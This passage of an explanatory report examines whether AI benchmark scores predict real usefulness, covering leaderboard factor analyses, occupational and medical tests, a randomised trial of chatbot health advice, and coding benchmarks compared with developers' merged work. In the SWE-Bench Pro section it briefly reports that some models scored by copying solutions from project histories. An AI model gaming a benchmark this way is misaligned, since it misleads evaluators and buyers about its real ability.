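Model size raises the same problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed OpenLLM Leaderboard scores for models with known parameter counts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually means better scores. By Zhu's account of the results, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and correlated with parameter count. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models that did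 well for their size on one test still tended to do so on others.

Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis suits people better than AI models. It doesn't allow for a design parameter, such as a model's size, that predicts scores on nearly every test, because psychologists know of none in people. In his alternative, a model's size affects several separate capabilities, which then affect its scores, with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, this alternative fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that computer scientists had derived from the relationship between size and performance.

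### Do work-like benchmarks measure something separate?

If the economic benchmarks measured a skill that exam questions don't, their scores should have something in common beyond the general factor. Zhu checked this with a structural test, which counts factors, and a predictive test, which measures how well some scores forecast others. The results of the two tests seemed to conflict.

The structural test compares the real scores with random numbers. With each benchmark's variance set to 1, the twelve have a total variance of 12. The strongest pattern in the real scores accounted for 9.53 of that total, while the strongest pattern in random data would rarely exceed 1.79. The second strongest accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data could produce. The test therefore indicated one factor, and the result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

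Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors extracted from them explained 80.8%, a small but reliable gain.

These results are compatible because the structural test is much stricter. The general factor accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, which leaves 2.47 for everything else, and a second factor would have needed nearly two thirds of that to pass. A pattern far too weak to count as a second dimension of ability can still improve a forecast slightly. For example, if one developer's models are a little better at operating software than their general level suggests, a forecaster who knows this will make smaller errors. Zhu also points out that 96 configurations are a small sample for counting factors but enough to detect a modest gain in prediction.

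Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain is not good evidence that work-like benchmarks are special. Three factors improved predictions with the linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees.

When Zhu forced the scores into three factors, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a general-knowledge quiz that penalises false answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than either customer-service test, so "work" is not a good name for the factor. The number of factors also depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites studies that found three among 29 models and eight among 60.

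To predict each economic benchmark, Zhu always used the other three along with the eight academic ones, so the 77% doesn't show how well exam questions alone predict work-like tasks. The high correlations between the two groups suggest that the academic benchmarks would do fairly well on their own.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covered 53 models and a wider range of tests, with similar results. Rankings on two benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often agreed no more closely than rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. A benchmark's label is therefore a poor guide to which tasks its scores will predict best.

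By contrast, model rankings on benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. A buyer who cares about bias or about which requests a model refuses can't assume that the most capable model will do best on either.

### Epoch AI's single index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number should summarise those differences reasonably well. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. The scale reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, which can differ from how hard they are for people.

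Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress. The lead may also be within the margin of error. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 with a score of 147, the 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

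Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which can rank models differently. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. This fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that Anthropic's models scored higher in software than on the general index across most generations. They also scored lower in mathematics, although the gap was within one point for two recent models.

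A buyer who chose a programming model by the general index would have picked Astra over the model with the better software score. But specialisation of this size matters only between close competitors. Astra leads o3 by 19 points on the general index, and a difference of two or three points between subjects would not reverse that lead.

Hong reports that the two models that led the index in November 2026 both fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, so a top score doesn't show that a model's work is acceptable.

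### Tests for particular occupations

A general score could still be a poor guide to a particular occupation. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a separate test for each of 43 occupations in GDPval and checked whether these tests predicted models' GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did.

To write the tests, the researchers had a language model play a worker in each occupation and produce requests the worker might send to a chatbot. A more capable model checked that the requests were realistic and answerable. Each occupation had at least 50 requests, and for each request another language model judged whether the tested model's answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks, so the tests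 would be valuable if they predicted GDPval scores well.

The team ranked ten models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on each occupation's test and on the GDPval tasks for the same occupation. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.67. The occupational tests matched or beat general benchmarks in most comparisons, and the researchers report that seven out of nine were statistically significant.

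This somewhat supports matching the test to the job, which also seems to help in hiring, but how much of the advantage came from the match is unclear. Wan and colleagues also built tests for 40 work activities, and model rankings on 20 of them correlated at 0.86, on average, with rankings on the other 20. If rankings barely change between activities, knowledge of a particular occupation can't explain much of the prediction.

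The occupational tests might instead have done well because they resemble GDPval in form. Both compare the written answers that models give to work requests, whereas many general benchmarks check for a single correct answer. Researchers could check this by using the accountants' test to predict GDPval scores for nurses. If it predicted them as well as the nurses' own test did, the match to the occupation would not be the reason.

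Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate. A correlation of 0.67 from ten models has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.91, so the test could be almost useless or a better predictor than nearly anything used in hiring. With 100 models, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.77.

The wide interval applies to the correlation for a single occupation. The average over 43 occupations is more certain because some errors cancel out, but every correlation uses the same ten models. If those models are unusual, all the correlations will be off in the same direction, and adding more occupations won't correct that. The researchers favoured cheaper models, so the result may not hold for the best models now on sale.

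Models also perform similarly on some kinds of work, which leaves little difference for a test to predict. Among the 40 activities, models differed most when they had to instruct or advise someone and least when they had to check or maintain records. An employer who wants help with record-keeping may do nearly as well with a low-ranked model as with a high-ranked one, however accurate the ranking is.

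### Commonsense quizzes

A single quiz can predict much less than an average of many benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) evaluated 23 openly available models from six families on four multiple-choice tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that should draw on similar reasoning. In one of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag, models choose the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Another covers the physical properties and uses of objects. The eight other tasks included recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what someone with a mistaken belief would think.

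Quiz scores clearly predicted performance on two of the eight tasks, one about mistaken beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. Results for sarcasm were mixed. For four other tasks, no positive correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. For the last task, recognising what a sentence implies without stating it, some correlations were negative.

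A model's quiz rank differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, the expected difference is (n² − 1)/3n, which is 7.7 places for 23 models. On average, a quiz ranking therefore predicted rank on another task only slightly better than a random ranking would.

Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether the quizzes predicted anything that general ability did not. After they controlled for each model's size, family and scores on three tests that did not involve common sense, no correlation remained statistically significant. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because so many controls use up much of the information in a sample of 23 models. If the controls take up nine degrees of freedom, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

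The researchers also left out one family of models at a time and predicted its scores from the other five. Adding quiz scores to model size and control test scores clearly improved the predictions for the same two tasks. At best, the predictions explained 48% of the variance in accuracy on mistaken beliefs and 45% on physical events. For sarcasm and one of the social reasoning tasks, they were worse than always guessing the average. Common sense quizzes seem to help somewhat in predicting how new models will perform, but only on certain tasks.

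Other researchers had published versions of the quizzes with flawed questions removed or reworded, but these did not improve prediction. Most ranked models in much the same order as the originals. The main exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, a quiz about ambiguous references, which correlated at only 0.35 with the task on mistaken beliefs, compared with 0.88 for the original. Better questions may still be worth having, but a developer can't assume they will improve prediction.

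Short outcome tests could explain some of the weak results. One social reasoning task had only 31 questions, so a model that would get half of such questions right could easily score 9 points too high or too low by chance. If models' true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that much chance error would reduce a true correlation of 0.79 to about 0.59. But the quizzes also poorly predicted the task with the most questions, 201, so chance error can't be the whole explanation.

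The choice of models and the scoring method also limit how far the result generalizes. Gevers and Daelemans tested models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, including old families such as OPT and Pythia. They scored each model on the answer it assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason or write a reply. The study is good evidence against treating a commonsense score as proof of broad social understanding, but much weaker evidence about today's leading models or about an average of many benchmarks, where the quirks of any one benchmark matter less.

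### A contest with hidden tasks

In a 2025 contest to build AI agents for industrial maintenance, teams' public ranking on one track did not predict their ranking on hidden tasks (the correlation was −0.13). *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues from this result that leaderboards should report how well their rankings hold up on new tasks. The recommendation is sensible, but the contest provides little evidence about whether model rankings hold up.

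The contest had 149 registered teams, but the correlation covers only 13. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) explains that most teams never produced a valid entry with a score above zero. In the track with the negative correlation, teams wrote the code that carries out a fixed plan for a job such as diagnosing a faulty chiller. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the rankings compared the software around it, whereas a leaderboard compares models that may differ enormously.

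Each ranking also depended on only 11 scenarios. The leading team solved eight of the public scenarios (73%) and five of the hidden ones (45%), while two other teams rose from five to seven. The 13 teams had only five distinct public scores, so one more success could move a team up several places.

Luck has a large effect on such short tests. A team with an even chance of solving each scenario would have a standard error of about 15 points. Suppose that the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Two sets of 11 scenarios that measured exactly the same skill would then correlate at only:

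10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31

The 95% interval for the observed correlation is about −0.64 to 0.45, which includes 0.31. The public and hidden scenarios could have tested the same skill and still produced this result. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports the interval and calls the finding only suggestive, but its introduction cites the contest as evidence for the much firmer claim that overall scores don't predict performance in deployment.

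In the contest's other track, where teams improved the planning instead, public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. But the average score fell by 11 points on the hidden scenarios, so the public results predicted teams' ranking better than their scores. Part of the fall was probably because teams could submit up to 50 times and the organisers took each team's best public result, which was likely to include some good luck. The hidden scenarios also included types of equipment that the public ones did not.

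*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites somewhat better evidence that agent rankings can change from task to task. In a comparison of six dissimilar agent benchmarks, the correlations between rankings were between 0.32 and 0.85. The highest is close to what Zhu found, but at 0.32, one benchmark would be a poor basis for choosing an agent for another kind of task.

### Predicting tests and predicting work

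All these studies use test scores to predict other test scores, not what a model achieved for the people who used it. Their correlations therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.31 that Sackett and colleagues estimate between cognitive ability tests and job performance. They are more like the correlation between two college admission exams, which you would expect to be high.

Scores on different benchmarks can also correlate for reasons unrelated to useful work. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes correlated more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Developers may also prepare their models for several of a leaderboard's tests at once, which would raise those scores together and strengthen the general factor even if the models became no better at anything else.

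A high correlation between two benchmarks says surprisingly little about work, even if one of them is known to predict it. Suppose that a puzzle benchmark correlates at a with a more realistic benchmark, and that the realistic one correlates at b with performance at work. The puzzle benchmark's own correlation with work can then lie anywhere in the range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the puzzle benchmark correlates at 0.79 with the realistic one, and the realistic one correlates at an assumed 0.50 with work, the puzzle benchmark's correlation with work could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.93. If the puzzle benchmark predicts work only through what it shares with the realistic one, the correlation is the product of the two, or about 0.40. But models may also score well on the puzzle benchmark through habits that are useless or harmful at work, such as always giving an answer when it would be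 better to ask a question. The puzzle benchmark's correlation with work is guaranteed to be positive only if the realistic benchmark's correlation with work is above 0.61, which is higher than Sackett and colleagues' estimate for any single hiring method.

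## Medical exam questions and the people who consult chatbots

Medical advice is one of the few uses of AI for which researchers have compared benchmark scores with what people achieved with a model's help. By 2024, language models could answer medical licensing questions well enough to pass, and one in six American adults was asking chatbots about health at least once a month. A good exam score does not by itself show that the advice is safe to rely on, because the exam tests only the model's answer, and a sick person still has to decide what to do with it.

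### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. The University of Oxford led the study, which ran from August to October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

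The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. They got credit for the conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions.

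| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to the level of care people chose, and it made them worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

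The 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them may overstate how much worse the users did. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that listed many conditions would have had an advantage over the participants, who named only 1.33 on average. The question about care allowed only one answer, which makes it a fairer comparison. On that question, the models alone were right 56% of the time on average, about 12 points more often than their users. Someone who followed a model's direct answer would still have gone to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten.

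### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

To see whether an exam would have revealed the problem, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition relevant to one of the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Yet in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. According to mivision, Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior authors, told the press that "we cannot rely on standardised tests alone" to decide whether such systems are safe for the public. The trial supports him, because a model's passing score did not show that people could use it well enough.

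The trial is much weaker evidence about whether exams rank models correctly. Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, but they compared 30 combinations of model and scenario. That tests whether a model that does well on pneumonia questions also helps people with the pneumonia scenario. A scenario can be hard for users for reasons unrelated to the model, such as how familiar the illness is. Some of the exam scores were also noisy because they rested on very few questions, with only six for the tinnitus scenario.

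Comparing how the models rank alone and with users would take many more than three models. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions when it worked alone, but GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions slightly more often than Llama 3's users did, a difference well within the margin of error. Command R+ came last on both measures.

Developers also test medical chatbots by having another model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people and seems more realistic than an exam. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both much higher than the human participants' rates. They were also far too consistent, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or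 none did.

The simulated results predicted the human ones poorly. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing the level of care, real users advised by GPT-4o scored about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no visible relationship with any of the three models. Each of these estimates rests on ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But a developer relying on the simulation would have expected nearly twice as many users to identify a relevant condition as actually did.

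### What users left out and what they took away

When the models had the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. That fell to 69% on average in the transcripts of their conversations with users, and users included a relevant condition in their final answers only about 34% of the time.

Part of the first loss came from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say.

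The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave a UK participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, a medically important detail that gave the model some reason to answer differently. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and rest at home was dangerous advice for either person.

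The second loss happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

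A rough calculation shows why a better exam score might barely help. Let m be the chance that a relevant condition comes up in the conversation, and k the chance that the user then includes it in the answer. If nobody names a relevant condition without the model's help, the user's chance of success is:

m × k = 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.34

Some people probably knew the answer themselves, so the true k may be lower than 0.49. If a new model named a relevant condition 100% of the time when working alone, up from 95%, and m rose in proportion, to 0.72, the user's chance of success would rise by less than 2 points, to about 35%. If users instead kept every relevant condition that the existing models mentioned, their chance of success would double to 69%.

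Testing the model alone doesn't measure k or what the user leaves out. The question writer has already chosen which facts to include, and the examiner marks the model's answer without considering how a frightened reader would interpret it. Collecting the facts is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases.

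### Old models and healthy participants

The most obvious objection is that the three models are out of date. None was a reasoning model, and all are far behind the best models of late 2026. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. On the rough calculation above, that would depend on whether the new models were better at questioning people and explaining their advice, which extra medical knowledge does not guarantee.

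The participants were also healthy people who received £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone in real pain has more reason to keep asking questions, and can check for a symptom the chatbot asks about. But participants were calm and, unlike real patients, had their symptoms written down in front of them. It is hard to say which way these differences would push the results. Because the control group worked under the same conditions, the differences are a bigger problem for the comparison between users and the models alone than for the finding that chatbots did not help.

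All ten scenarios also involved common conditions, which people may recognise or find easily on a health website. Chatbots could help more with rare ones, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* lends this some support. In that trial, 68 medical students worked on cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without it 32.4%. For a case of a disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85% and zero. A model can therefore greatly improve a person's diagnoses, but medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a sensible suggestion, so the result may not carry over to the public.

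### Newer models and real patients

The largest later study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used real symptoms but a different outcome measure. This Google study used the Fitbit app to recruit 13,917 people who wanted to discuss their own symptoms, and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information by asking questions, either from a standard medical interview or of their own choosing. An answer counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

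The four interviewing versions were accurate in roughly 72% to 78% of cases and, according to Breda and colleagues, were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led version. This is good evidence that much of the first loss in the Oxford trial is avoidable, because people can supply the necessary facts if the chatbot asks for them. All this was done with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that was already old by 2026.

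But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users concluded from them, and had no comparison group without AI. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would choose the right care. The accuracy figures also cover only people who reported a diagnosis. Some had already been diagnosed when they spoke to the chatbot, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

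People do seem to like being asked questions. In a smaller Google experiment with 130 people, participants preferred a chatbot that asked for more context over the ordinary version (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Better Health Conversations*). They rated it more helpful and better suited to their situation, though the study did not check whether its answers were right.

Ordinary models still often skip the questions. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients who opened with vague messages. In nine of the twelve first replies, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. One patient wrote that they were vomiting, perhaps from food poisoning. The patient later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, a potentially life-threatening combination, but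 none of the three models had asked at the start about long-term illness or regular medication.

Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first. With it, none of the twelve first replies gave premature advice, but only one model asked the diabetic patient about illness or medication. The study used four scripts and no real users, so it can show that newer models have this habit, but not how often it harms anyone.

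The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. The models were right 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format and 70.1% when given messages like those a patient might write. But these messages came from researchers and probably contained facts a real patient would have left out.

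Newer models have not removed the second loss either, even when the user is a doctor. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested physicians on clinical cases and let them consult GPT-5.4. Their answers improved modestly but still scored below those of the best models working alone. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

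Real clinics have begun to try such systems. At one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that randomised real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Its main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication, so it tested something different from the Oxford trial.

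A Chinese trial is closer to a repeat of the Oxford trial. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people, nearly five times as many as in Oxford, and gave them either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Each participant made a first guess about one of 48 written cases, used the assigned tool, and answered again, according to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces. The trial finished in July 2025, but the researchers do not seem to have published the results. No published trial seems to have combined a current model, people who are actually ill, a group without AI, and a record of what the patients decided.

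### Testing a model and testing a pair

The Oxford researchers tested a model with exam questions, but they wanted to know how well a person and a model perform together. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose measuring an AI system's usefulness as the change in what its user can do. One version of their measure compares the user's performance with and without the system. In the Oxford trial, that change was about −13 percentage points for naming a relevant condition and roughly zero for choosing the level of care. Neither number can be calculated from the model's own score, which does not measure how people perform without the model.

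The Oxford result applies when someone with little medical training decides what to tell the model and what to do with the reply. Exam scores may still be relevant to other medical uses. If a clinic gave a model complete records and acted directly on its answers, the model's performance alone would be a much better guide to the outcome.

Hiring has only a partial counterpart to this problem. An applicant who takes a reasoning test is usually the person who will do the job. The mismatch is greater for jobs such as financial adviser, where the client also has to understand the analysis. An employer who tested only the analysis could hire someone whose clients misunderstand good advice and make poor decisions.

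Besides written exams, medical schools use practical exams to find out whether a future doctor can talk to patients. These exams test skills such as taking a medical history, so they are a kind of work sample. Researchers have begun to borrow from this tradition. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) adapts a scale for rating how doctors interact with patients, which has also been used to select medical students, and applies it to conversations from the Oxford trial.

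Employees and their colleagues also have months to learn how to work together, whereas each participant in the Oxford trial had at most two short sessions with an unfamiliar chatbot. Regular users may learn what to mention and when to doubt the answer. Developers can also change a model's behavior much faster than an employer can change a worker's. Hua and colleagues stopped the premature advice with a single instruction, though they did not test whether patients then made better decisions.

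## Coding benchmarks and the work developers finish

In the Oxford medical trial, the result depended on what a person did with the model's advice. Programming is similar, because a developer decides what to ask for, checks the code and keeps or discards it. But programmers leave a detailed public record of their work, so researchers can look for signs that a higher-scoring model helps developers finish more of it.

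Coding benchmarks also resemble the job far more closely than coloured grids or exam questions do. If even their scores are only weakly related to finished work, the artificiality of puzzles can't be the only reason tests predict poorly, and more realistic tests would be in doubt too.

### How SWE-Bench Pro scores a model

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks that the company Scale AI built from the histories of 41 software projects. Each task is based on a change in which a programmer fixed a bug or added a feature. The model receives the project as it was before the change, along with a description of the change, and has to write the code itself. The programmers' solutions average 107 lines across four files.

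One task comes from Open Library, which aims to create a web page for every published book. Its import software got details such as titles and authors mainly from Amazon and one other source, and the model has to add Google Books as a fallback. If Google Books returns several matches for one book number, the software should log a warning and skip the book.

Scoring is automatic and uses two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the earlier version and should pass once the new feature works. The second set passes on the earlier version and should still pass if the new code has not broken anything. A model solves a task only if its code passes both sets, and its score is the share of tasks it solves in one attempt. Most published scores cover the 731 tasks that Scale AI has made public.

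The tests sometimes expect a function to have a particular name, so Scale AI added written requirements that supply such details. When Deng and colleagues withheld these requirements, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The requirements make the scoring fairer, but they also remove part of the job, because working programmers often get a vague request and have to find out what the person wants.

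In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject working code for lacking details the task description never mentioned, while others have tests that cover too little, so incomplete code passes. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

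The top score had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 76% without lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Part of a top-scoring model's lead may therefore have little to do with programming skill.

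### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days, and most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a difference of 10.8 points.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment. Normally, people who choose the newest model may be better programmers or may save their hardest tasks for it, and either would distort a comparison between models. In June, the same people lost access to the model and then regained it, regardless of what they wanted.

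The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A developer proposes a change to a project in a "pull request", and merging the request adds the change to the project. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one proposed change during the model's first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of proposed changes merged within seven days.

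The analysis compares how the two groups' merge rates changed. Suppose the rate among Fable 5 users fell from 95% to 92% when they lost the model, while the other group's rate fell from 94% to 92% over the same days. Something that affected everyone, such as a holiday, would probably explain two percentage points of the Fable 5 users' decline, and losing the model would explain the remaining one. In the actual study, Hua compared each developer with their own record and averaged the effects of losing Fable 5 and regaining it.

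Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The method assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension. To check this, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. If the assumption held, the difference should have been about zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is compatible with the assumption but too imprecise to confirm it.

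Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades, comparing their 15,442 proposed changes in the week before each release and the week after.

| Change of model | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
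| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| Five upgrades together | | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Access to Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |

The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise results, so the upgrades from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and from 4.8 to 5 account for about 85% of the total weight.

Developers who upgraded also did not clearly finish more work. Across these five upgrades and one earlier one, their weekly merged changes rose 2.4% relative to those of developers who did not upgrade (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

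### What the null result can rule out

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but the better models may still have made a difference. The intervals show which effects the data make unlikely, and how informative that is depends on how large an effect it was reasonable to expect.

Fable 5 users got 91.8% of their proposed changes merged during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 8.2 points. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would have cut the number of unmerged changes by about half.

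Fable 5 fails 20.0% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 30.8% for Opus 4.8, a reduction of 35%. If developers used Fable 5 for everything and it reduced the 8.2% of changes that go unmerged in the same proportion, the merge rate would rise by roughly 2.9 points (0.35 × 8.2), which is a fairer target.

Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the group's changes in its first three days, 0.9% during the suspension and only 26.9% afterwards. Its average share in the two periods with access was therefore about 54 points higher than during the suspension. That lowers the expected rise to 0.54 × 2.9, or about 1.6 points, and Hua observed 1.4. The observed rise is close to what we would expect if the benchmark gain carried over fully, but it is also compatible with no effect.

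Hua cautions against comparing benchmark points with merge-rate points, because the tasks and starting levels differ. The proportional assumption is crude, since developers may abandon a change for reasons no model could affect, such as losing interest in a feature. The calculation still shows that the suspension alone can't settle the question. Hua's own estimate for a change that actually used Fable 5 is +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

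The low share of 26.9% is also hard to interpret. It may mean that developers didn't miss Fable 5 much, but until 7 July Anthropic limited how much of their allowance subscribers could use on it, and the company had just released another model. A further third of the changes, most of them from a single developer, credited Claude without naming a version. Fable 5's share was about 41% when this third is excluded.

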